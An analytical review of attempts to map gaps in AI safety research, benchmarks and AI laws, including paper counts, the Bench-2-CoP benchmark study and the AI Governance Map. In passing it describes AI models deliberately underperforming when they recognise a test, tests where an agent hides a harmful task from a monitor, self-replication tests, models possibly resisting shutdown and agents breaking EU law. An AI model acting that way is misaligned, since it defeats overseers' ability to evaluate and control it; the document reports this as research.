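Silva and Oduro counted papers to test their argument that the field of AI safety ignores racism against Black people. The count covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. The machine learning conferences supply 76 per cent of the papers.

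An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when uncertain, so that few relevant papers would be lost. A later version of the model reread the 8,374 papers in the safety and ethics classes and dropped those that treated safety or ethics as a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

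Silva and Oduro took a narrow definition of safety from the policies of leading AI companies. It covers work to understand the most capable models, make them behave as intended, and prevent misuse, catastrophe and the loss of human control. They classify work on making image classifiers more accurate on blurred pictures as reliability, and usually classify work on social bias in language models as ethics. By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

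Three of the 19 safety topics account for 72 per cent of the papers: interpretability (761), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Several topics connected with catastrophic risk have very few papers, with 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) and one on biological risk.

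Those numbers are low partly because of how Silva and Oduro counted. Each paper appears only under its main topic, so a paper on an attack that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen would probably count as red-teaming. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities often publish the test as a benchmark, and companies publish some experiments only on their blogs, so a topic with one paper in this count may have dozens elsewhere.

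### Evidence from people and deployed systems

The model also recorded the methods and kinds of evidence in each abstract, and a paper could have several. An automated metric is a score that a program calculates, such as the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
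| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Over six years, these conferences accepted about 24 safety papers that used data from participants, 17 that drew on deployed systems, and 9 that audited a system.

These labels bring Silva and Oduro's count closer to an evidence gap map than the count by Strauss and colleagues, which gives the number of alignment papers but not what the researchers observed. A grid with the 19 topics in rows and the kinds of evidence in columns could show, for example, whether anyone has studied red-teaming on a deployed system. Silva and Oduro's paper does not include such a grid, but its totals show how empty it would be. The nine audits, for example, could fill at most nine of the 19 cells in the audit column. The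 grid would also lack the outcomes that gap maps usually include, so a funder could not use it to find which safeguards have been tested against which harms.

Silva and Oduro checked several of the labels by having a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, relabel samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed this test. One author then judged the 131 labels on which the models differed and chose the original label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed, where both may have made the same mistake.

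Silva and Oduro report no check of the labels for methods and evidence, which is a serious omission because the categories of most interest are so small. If the model wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the other safety papers as having data from participants, those errors would account for about 22 of the 24 entries. The true number could also be higher than 24, since the model labelled papers from their titles and abstracts only, and these do not always mention that people were recruited.

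The difference between safety and ethics papers is much more reliable than the exact percentages. If safety papers used data from participants as often as ethics papers do, about 214 safety papers would use it. For extraction errors to explain the whole difference, the model would have to have missed nearly nine in ten of those papers while still finding participant data in hundreds of ethics abstracts, which is unlikely.

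Some of the other 99 per cent of safety research may also involve people. Silva and Oduro's coding rules have a separate label for human evaluation, which presumably covers people who rate a model's answers, but the paper gives no percentage for it.

Neither count reflects the quality of the studies. A careful study of one deployed system could settle a question that fifty benchmark papers leave open, but it would still count as one paper. Anthropic's Clio, for example, analyses users' conversations with Claude while protecting their privacy, and few outsiders have comparable data. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build products on its models. A coder would need to record that limit as well, because the label "deployed system" alone suggests broader coverage than the study has.

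### How the definition of safety moves the gaps

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the field by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), uses a far broader definition of AI safety than Silva and Oduro did. It treats AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering long done for aircraft and medicines. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of 2,783 records.

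The largest topic in their review is noise and outliers, with 110 papers on problems such as wrong labels in training data. Most of these papers would not count as safety research under Silva and Oduro's definition. The smallest topic is undesirable behaviour, with 20 papers, including work on agents that tamper with their own rewards and on the danger of superintelligent AI. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has 21 papers, or 5.5 per cent of the total, while interpretability makes up 35 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.

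That difference arises mainly because a broad definition of safety adds hundreds of papers on ordinary reliability, and partly because interpretability is a broader category than mechanistic interpretability. The earlier search date does not explain it. In Silva and Oduro's data, research on understanding models made up a larger share of safety papers in 2020 (56 per cent) than in 2025 (33 per cent).

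Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness and related work as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27 per cent as safety. It put 31 per cent under reliability, 32 per cent under general machine learning and 10 per cent under ethics. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the ethics papers. The two studies would therefore use largely different sets of papers to identify which safety topics lack research.

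The shortage of real-world evidence depends less on the definition used than the ranking of topics does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that only 7 of 383 papers (1.8 per cent) mainly reported real-world testing, and most of those concerned robots. However, they excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one area of application. That rule makes sense for a review of general methods, but it probably removed studies of AI in a particular hospital or bank, which would provide much of the evidence on deployed systems.

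### Evidence under the heading of ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later mapped safety and ethics together in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysing 3,555 papers, about half from each field. For ethics, they used every paper from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the social effects of AI. For safety, they added work from 35 research groups and individual authors to the collection from their 2025 review. They found that participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help to design or judge it, were almost absent from the safety papers.

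This result is partly due to how Silva and Oduro built the two collections. A researcher who tests a safeguard with the people it affects, and presents the work at FAccT, appears in the map as an ethics researcher. The evidence labels do not have this problem, because the model applied the same ones to both fields. About 203 ethics papers draw on deployed systems, compared with 17 safety papers, so a map of safety alone would omit 92 per cent of this evidence. Such papers make up only 3.4 per cent of the two fields combined.

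Many of those 203 papers probably concern older systems, such as face recognition or software that screens job applicants, and reveal little about current language models. But some clearly belong in a safety map. Silva and Oduro describe papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm users who write in African American English. The model classed these papers as ethics. In a map whose rows are interventions, they would go in the rows for filters and alignment training, beside studies of how well those methods prevent harmful answers, so readers would see this harm as well as the benefits.

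Silva and Oduro found that 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this difference arises because the classification rule assigns social bias to ethics. But of the 254 papers across both fields that focus on race, 3 describe the harm in the language of safety, and this count does not depend on the rule. This shows that researchers seldom treat racial harm as a safety problem. Judging whether they study it enough would require an estimate of how serious the harm is.

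Other relevant work appeared outside the ten conferences. As evidence of harm, Silva and Oduro cite a 2024 *Nature* article in which Hofmann and colleagues found that language models make racist judgements about people based on their dialect. The count includes no journals, so it omits this article. It also omits CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, although researchers in that field study how people use technology and have an obvious interest in AI.

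A search that followed references between AI safety and AI ethics would not find much of this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. About 60 per cent of safety papers and 75 per cent of ethics papers never referred to the other field. The scores are rough. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, the kappas for agreement with the model were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for how far a paper combined the two fields' ideas. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, a team making a safety map would be wise to search ethics, human-computer interaction and the journals from the start.

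### Why so few safety researchers study people

Some safety questions do not need evidence from people. For example, a researcher who thinks that a certain part of a model stores a fact can alter that part and see whether the model's answer changes. The low share of evidence from people in interpretability is therefore less worrying than a low share would be for risks that depend on how people respond, such as manipulation or excessive trust in a chatbot's advice.

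*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers spent years developing ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with them. When others tested that assumption on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the system and make worse decisions. An automated metric for the quality of explanations would not have revealed that.

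Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why studies of people are rare. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that more evidence was needed on how AI affects people, and several with technical training criticised their own field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to one score. The researchers disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Interviews and other qualitative methods, which can help explain how a harm comes about, stood out as valued but little used.

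The obstacles that affected them most were lack of time, lack of money and difficulty finding participants. Some also described pressure from supervisors or institutions. People who wanted to do such studies report that they could not, which suggests that much of the shortage is real and not just a result of narrow searches or misplaced labels.

The sample probably overstates support for this kind of research. The team recruited mainly through one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together and paid no one to take part, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Even in this group, the 32 technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than the others did and worked with other disciplines less often. Money for participants would remove one obstacle, but technical researchers would also have to accept the results as evidence.

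## Benchmark questions sorted by the risks in the EU Code of Practice

Benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores developers publish with new models, can also reveal gaps. Bench-2-CoP, published by Prandi and colleagues in August 2025, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into categories from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The model put more than half of the questions under the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, and none under evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research.

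The zeros are probably right for those six benchmarks, but they are wrong for the whole field because researchers had already published tests of all three capabilities.

### The Code's list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code is a voluntary way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them a year later.

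The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. It names four risks that developers must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also lists potential sources of risk, including 14 capabilities, such as hacking or long-term planning, and 10 propensities (things a model tends to do), such as hallucinating or ignoring the law. This list is explicitly incomplete and is meant to help developers identify risks, so an item without benchmark questions is not in itself a breach of the Code.

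Prandi and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. Their list omits the capability to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights. It also omits misalignment with human values, which the final Code lists separately from misalignment with human intent. So their map cannot show whether benchmarks neglect either one.

### How the model sorted the questions

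The researchers chose benchmarks that developers often cite in the documents released with their models:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exam questions | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 |
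| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 |

Only BBQ and TruthfulQA focus on a particular kind of harmful or false answer. The other benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning. The study's count of 115,700 MMLU questions is also misleading. It matches the full dataset, which includes 99,842 questions meant for training, while the test set has only 14,042. Developers therefore do not use about half of the study's benchmark questions to score models.

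Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question using the question's text, its answer and a short definition of every category. It could assign several labels or none. A label applied if the question directly tested that capability or propensity, if answering correctly required it, or if the question was mainly about it. For example, the model labelled a puzzle about pushing a boulder across a grid as a test of long-term planning.

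To check the labels, five researchers coded a validation sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. At least two of them independently coded about 120 of these, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini's labels matched the researchers' labels more closely than those from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. For capabilities, its precision was 78 per cent, its recall 76 per cent and its kappa 0.75. For propensities, the figures were 85 per cent, 83 per cent and 0.82.

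These averages barely reflect the rare categories. If the final counts are roughly right, a sample drawn this way would contain only about 47 capability labels, with about 34 for processing multiple modalities (text, images, sound and so on) and probably none for hacking, weapons or autonomy. The agreement on capabilities therefore comes mostly from one category, which the researchers consider misleading. Most of its 9,502 questions are text-only, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words.

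The instructions may also have caused Gemini to miss some relevant questions. The Code's item on self-replication covers models that copy themselves, improve themselves or modify the environment they run in. Gemini received a shorter definition, "Altering own code or behavior", which does not mention copying, so it might not have matched a question about a model copying itself to another server to this item.

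Still, the zeros are plausible. If the benchmarks had contained ten questions on evading oversight, and Gemini had found them at its average rate, the chance of missing all ten would have been less than one in a million (0.24 to the power of 10). For Gemini to have missed many questions in these categories, its recall would have to be far worse for them than for the others.

### Two headline figures from the same counts

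In one version of the paper, the headline figures are that 53.7 per cent of the questions concern hallucination and 28.9 per cent discriminatory bias. In the other, they are 61.6 per cent for hallucination and 31.2 per cent for unreliable performance.

The published counts reproduce both sets of figures. The 53.7 per cent is the number of questions labelled as hallucination divided by all the questions (104,640 ÷ 194,955). For the 61.6 per cent, the researchers calculated the share separately for each benchmark and then averaged the six shares:

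(35.8 + 6.9 + 83.0 + 74.1 + 76.6 + 93.4) / 6 = 61.6

The numbers on the left are for BIG-Bench Hard, BBQ, CommonsenseQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The researchers reweighted the questions to stop MMLU from dominating the results, but this gives one TruthfulQA question the same weight as about 146 MMLU questions.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
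|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Harmful use of capabilities | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, automating AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Hallucination ranks first whether every question or every benchmark counts equally, and risks with no questions stay at zero under any weighting. The order of bias and unreliability depends on the method. BBQ, one of the six benchmarks, supplies 96 per cent of the bias questions, so bias has a larger share when questions count equally than when benchmarks do. The percentages cannot be added together because one question can have several labels.

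The rise in harmful use from 1.0 to 12.4 per cent comes entirely from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini labelled 1,852 of that benchmark's 2,500 questions as harmful use, 1,852 as hallucination and 1,855 as unreliable performance, so it probably gave the same set of labels to nearly the same questions. Most of the benchmark's questions are difficult academic problems, and few of those labelled as harmful use can have tested whether a model would use its abilities to do harm. Prandi and colleagues nevertheless take the number of harmful-use labels as a sign that the risk is a high priority in the benchmark.

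The hallucination figure also needs caution. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the labels because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which was designed to draw out false statements, accounts for 738. Most of the questions are more accurately described as testing whether a model knows the right answer.

### How the choice of benchmarks produced the zeros

A model's written answer about how a program might copy itself does not show whether the model can do it. To test that, researchers have to give the model tools and a computer and observe what it does. None of the six benchmarks is built for this, so the zeros were predictable.

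Tests of the missing capabilities existed by August 2025. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven tasks in machine learning research. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the steps a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying its own parameters. SHADE-Arena, from June 2025, gives an agent an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and measures whether a second model monitoring the agent detects the harmful one.

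The choice of benchmarks also explains some of the very low counts. Bench-2-CoP has 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and 31 on hacking. WMDP, a public 2024 benchmark on hazardous knowledge, has 1,681 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Adding WMDP to the corpus would have multiplied the first count by about 100 and the second by about 65.

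Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they selected six benchmarks and that companies also use specialised outside evaluations, often confidential ones. They argue that these evaluations don't fill the gap because they are not part of a standard public system of accountability. That is a reasonable complaint about what developers publish. But six general benchmarks cannot support the paper's further conclusion that there are no established methods for detecting self-replication or automated AI research.

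Larger surveys report different results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that most test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for AI agents, rates coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high, and coverage of risks from several agents interacting as high. Bench-2-CoP, by contrast, found no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems. The agent survey's categories are broad, so a high rating does not mean that every capability within them is tested well.

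### A second view from the Joint Research Centre

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reviews benchmarks for each of the Code's four main risks, using a draft of the Code. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

Prandi and colleagues also produced totals for the four risks, by adding up the questions on capabilities and propensities that they thought could contribute to each one. The two studies nearly reverse each other on manipulation and cyber-attacks:

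| Risk | Total in Bench-2-CoP | Labels for the most direct capabilities | Vanschoren's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | 642 | Early stage |
| Cyber-attacks | 1,595 (0.8%) | 31 | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 (1.7%) | 17 | Several efforts under way |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | 0 for evading oversight, self-replication and automating AI research | Early stage |

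The total for manipulation is high because it includes every question on hallucination and bias, even though a factual error, such as a wrong date in a history exam, is not manipulation. The total also counts questions with several relevant labels more than once, so 88.2 per cent is not a true share. Only 642 labels concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Vanschoren considered tests designed for each risk. The tests for hacking include Meta's CyberSecEval, which measures both offensive skill and vulnerability to attack. Those for manipulation include an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. The study is better evidence about whether tests exist, but it is a short expert review, not a systematic search, so it can miss tests too.

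Both studies find little on loss of control. In Bench-2-CoP, 813 of the 844 loss-of-control labels are for misalignment, and most of those questions come from philosophy exams in MMLU. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down. The only measure Vanschoren names is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that can work alone for longer may be harder to control, but the measure does not show whether people could still stop it. Vanschoren does not mention RepliBench or SHADE-Arena, so there were probably more benchmarks in this area than the study suggests.

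### Public tests, private tests and knowledge

An empty cell in Bench-2-CoP shows a gap in one set of public tests. The gap matters even if companies run their own tests, because without public ones outsiders cannot compare models or check a developer's claims. Publishing a shared test could help, though a test of dangerous knowledge may be unsafe to publish.

Showing that nobody has tested a risk is much harder than showing that no benchmark covers it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the Code requires independent outside evaluations unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Those evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules. Before concluding that a risk is untested, a map-maker would have to ask developers, evaluators and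 government institutes as well as search for benchmarks.

Gaps in knowledge can remain even after plenty of testing. A model may deliberately perform badly when it recognises a test, so the Code requires developers to use methods that reduce this risk. AI Watch's *AI benchmarking nine challenges and way forward* (2025) reports that many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to measure. Even for hallucination, the category with the most questions in Bench-2-CoP, Prandi and colleagues point out that the questions do not cover long conversations or medical and legal advice.

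A small test can be more informative than a large number of loosely related questions. Bench-2-CoP has more than 1,300 questions under lawlessness, but most are from MMLU, and an exam question can at best show that a model knows a rule. *EU-Agent-Bench* gives AI agents harmless-looking requests that they can carry out legally or illegally, and compares their actions with the relevant EU law. LARA, a newer public test from the Dutch non-profit Aithos, also puts agents in realistic work situations. *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* (Willing, 2026) reports that leading models routinely failed LARA.

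## AI laws and policies classified by a language model

The AI Governance Map sorts laws and policies by risk, much as Bench-2-CoP sorted benchmark questions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the risks of AI, made it with CSET. A language model rated more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other documents on how well each covers 24 kinds of risk.

The map covers what policymakers have written, not research. Many laws may mention a risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Researchers may also be studying risks that hardly any law mentions. For example, risks from several AI systems interacting are among the least covered in the map, but the 2026 survey of safety benchmarks for AI agents rated test coverage of them as high.

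### The documents in AGORA

The documents come from AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a collection that CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory launched in July 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* how its staff search official sources, such as Congress.gov, and lists kept by other organisations. One person decides whether each document belongs. The document must deal with AI "directly and substantively", so a bill that mentions AI only in its opening findings does not qualify.

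AGORA excludes general laws, even where they apply to AI. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is not in AGORA, but a federal regulation applying it to discriminatory AI would be. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, AGORA aims to include all US federal laws and regulations on AI proposed or enacted since 2020. Its staff collect documents from US states and other countries ad hoc, and warn that these documents may not be representative.

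An entry in AGORA can be a whole law or part of one. The annual US defence authorisation act has provisions on AI scattered through it, and AGORA's staff enter those provisions as separate documents. One act of Congress can therefore count several times, while a law about AI alone would normally count once.

AGORA also has its own labels, assigned by people who read each document in full and decide which of 77 codes apply, such as bias, harm to physical health, or a requirement to evaluate AI systems. A codebook defines most of the codes in detail and gives examples and keywords for the harder ones. Coders consider only the parts of the text that have a practical effect, and a second person reviews their work. Even with a codebook, trained coders find some codes hard to apply consistently. When Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of people code the same 21 documents, agreement averaged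 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that works better for rare categories, but it was only 0.43 for the worst code.

### A model chosen on six documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the map in October 2025 on more than 950 AGORA documents. They first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole collection.

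Testing a model on six documents may be enough to rule out a bad one, but it shows little about how well the model judges any single risk. A model that misjudged a risk in one document out of ten would still have a 53 per cent chance of judging all six correctly (0.9 to the power of 6). And if none of the six dealt with AI welfare, for example, the test could not show whether the model would recognise a document that did.

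The update, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced in April, covers more than 1,000 documents. Besides risks, the model classified the sectors and organisations each document governs, the stages of an AI system's life it covers, its legislative status and the kinds of AI it names. The newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven reports that the team replaced the pilot's five-point coverage scale with a three-point scale of none, minimal and good. The team also revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident. A shorter scale leaves less room for arbitrary differences, but the model still has to determine whether a mention of a risk amounts to good coverage.

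The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that it has evaluated the method's reliability but that a systematic validation study is still under way. It uses spot checks to find errors and improve the tool. The team could also compare the model's ratings with the labels that people assigned to hundreds of documents in AGORA, since some of those labels, such as bias, overlap with the map's risks. The definitions differ, so some mismatches would not be errors, but a large mismatch would show the team where to look for them.

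### The fullest and emptiest categories

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Current dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security weaknesses and attacks; too little transparency or interpretability | Security weaknesses and attacks; governance failure; systems that are not capable or robust enough; loss of privacy; too little transparency |
| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | The same three, then power centralisation and environmental harm |

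Apart from governance failure, the categories with the most coverage mostly concern whether a system is secure, reliable and open to inspection. Those with the least coverage concern the economy and society, or subjects new to lawmakers.

In an earlier version of the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the team explained this pattern by suggesting that legislators were willing to focus on the safety of models rather than on "human centered risks". The current dashboard is more careful and gives several possible reasons, including how mature a topic is in policy debates and how easily a risk fits existing legal concepts.

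AGORA also excludes general laws unless a newer document applies them to AI. Competition law limits some concentrations of power, environmental law applies to data centres, and labour law protects workers whatever technology their employer uses. The map therefore probably understates how much the law covers power centralisation, environmental harm and economic devaluation.

A much smaller grid supports the finding on economic risks. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments against 29 risks. An instrument scored 0 if it did not address the risk, 1 if it referred to it, 2 if it contained some measures against it, and 3 if it also had a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed. One person did the scoring, and the grid may miss general law, as AGORA does.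 But the grid covers a separate set of documents and uses a stricter scale, so it is less likely that the gap comes only from the model's mistakes.

The document counts for each risk can also include bills and laws that are not in force. According to Learn By Doing With Steven, the model classified the vast majority of the documents as binding law, but only 44 per cent of those are enacted and current. Another 43 per cent are defunct and 12 per cent are proposals. Unless the user filters the map by status, a bill that died in committee counts as much as a law in force.

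The pilot's results for sectors have a similar weakness. Public administration, scientific research and national security had the most coverage, and hotels and food services, the arts, and real estate had the least. The high coverage is unsurprising because much US federal policy on AI directs government agencies. The low coverage depends on whether documents name the sector, because the model relies heavily on explicit terms. For example, a law against biased hiring software would protect a hotel's job applicants without mentioning hotels.

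### How "governance failure" came out on top

In the initiative's taxonomy, governance failure is the risk that regulation and oversight will not keep up with AI. It was the most covered risk in the pilot, but the team later noted on the project's website that the model did not understand the category well enough for that result to be used. The current dashboard lacks this note and lists governance failure as the second most covered risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns more generally that the model tends to overestimate coverage when a document contains language about governance.

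For example, suppose a bill requires a federal agency to appoint an AI officer, assess the risks of its systems and report to Congress every year. Much of the bill's text is about oversight and risk management, but none of it deals with regulators falling behind the technology. Someone using the narrow meaning of governance failure would rate the bill as giving it no coverage, while someone who thought any new oversight makes such a failure less likely might rate the coverage as good.

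Under the second meaning, nearly every document in AGORA would qualify, because the staff chose documents about the governance of AI. The number of documents in the category would therefore not indicate how much lawmakers worry that governance will fail.

Adding documents does not correct this kind of error, because the model's mistakes go in the same direction instead of averaging out. Policy documents share a vocabulary, and a phrase such as "risk management" raises the rating each time it occurs, so a larger collection produces a larger false cluster. The hallucination category in Bench-2-CoP grew in much the same way, since any wrong answer to a factual question counted. Transparency could have a milder version of the problem, because many laws use the word in passing. AI welfare is probably unaffected, since few documents use its vocabulary for anything else.

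Running the model again would not expose the mistake, because the model could give the same wrong rating every time. Someone has to read a sample of the documents with high ratings and find the passage that justifies each one. Clearer instructions may then help. The instructions for governance failure could limit the category to documents that deal with a weakness in governance itself, such as regulators who lack technical staff, and exclude those that merely create rules or assign oversight.

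A related project gives some evidence that clarifications work. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten reported AI incidents. When the models assigned incidents to the same 24 risks that the governance map uses, they came close to the two experts' agreement with each other. They did much worse at assigning each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts' joint answers less often than expected by chance. After the team added five clarifications to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement with each other. But the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

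### Five models compare ten policy documents

The governance map relies on one model's ratings, and another model might have produced a different map. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute studied how much the choice of model matters in a related task. They compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with each of nine other documents, including South Korea's framework law on AI and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

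ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities described in each document and assigned each activity to one of 15 categories, such as red-teaming or international cooperation. Five other models then received the same extracted activities and the same prompts. For every category, each model summarised what the two documents had in common and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

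The scores depended substantially on the model. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed especially often, and Nemotron tended to differ from the rest. The scores varied most on content authentication, which includes watermarks that identify AI-generated text or images. All five models started from ChatGPT-5.2's extraction, so the experiment did not measure extraction errors. Extraction is the step that most resembles the work behind the governance map.

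Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs, which compared the British agenda with a US executive order from 2023 and with the US action plan of 2025. The models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement among the experts as high, but their published scores imply that it was uneven, with any two experts differing by an average of 0.6 points on the first pair and 1.0 on the second. Some of the difference between models and experts is therefore ordinary disagreement between people.

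The experts may also have agreed more than they would have working from scratch, because they could see the models' extracted activities and summaries. Semitsu and colleagues think the gap arose partly because the five models, all with downloadable weights, had no detailed scoring guide. A stronger model with a better guide might do well. The study shows that researchers need to test models on each task before trusting the scores.

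Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote, and having people review the results. A vote would reduce the influence of a single outlying model. It would not have fixed the errors in the "governance failure" category if most of the models had made the same errors, and they might well have, since they would all have been given the same vague definition.

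### Finding documents with the map

The map is more useful as an index than as a ranking. Someone drafting rules on AI agents can use it to find and read the few documents rated as covering multi-agent risks. Another user might look for enacted documents that mention a compute threshold (a limit on training computation above which special rules apply) and sort them by jurisdiction. A reader who opens a document the model wrongly included loses a few minutes, but the same mistake would remain in a ranking.

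*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that shows these documents alongside reported incidents and risks from the academic literature. A policymaker can use it to see which risks have many incidents and few laws. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but the numbers are hard to compare directly because each incident has only one risk label, even when it involves several risks, whereas one law can count under many. Michaels and colleagues also caution that the governance data come largely from US sources and may not represent the rest of the world.

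Missing documents are harder to notice than wrongly included ones. Before claiming that no law deals with a risk, a researcher would have to search general laws, other countries' laws, and anything published after 23 March 2026, the date of the map's AGORA snapshot. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had a newer version by 16 June.

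## Risk coverage compared with expert estimates of harm

Few laws deal with risks from several AI systems interacting, and few conference papers test models for dangerous capabilities. Those gaps matter only if the topics deserve more work than they get. A funder could judge that by how much harm a risk may do, how much a new study would improve decisions, or whether researchers can study the question.

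These tests can give different results. Suppose a risk will cause 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that costs 30 units has an even chance of preventing half the harm or none of it. Adopting the safeguard would lose 5 units on average (0.5 × 50 − 30), so people should not adopt it. A study that settled whether it works would be worth up to 10 units (0.5 × (50 − 30)), because people would then adopt it only if it worked. Now suppose another risk will cause 1,000 units of harm, and a 30-unit safeguard is sure to prevent at least 100 of them. People should adopt that safeguard whatever a study finds, so the study is worth nothing for this decision, even though the risk is ten times as large.

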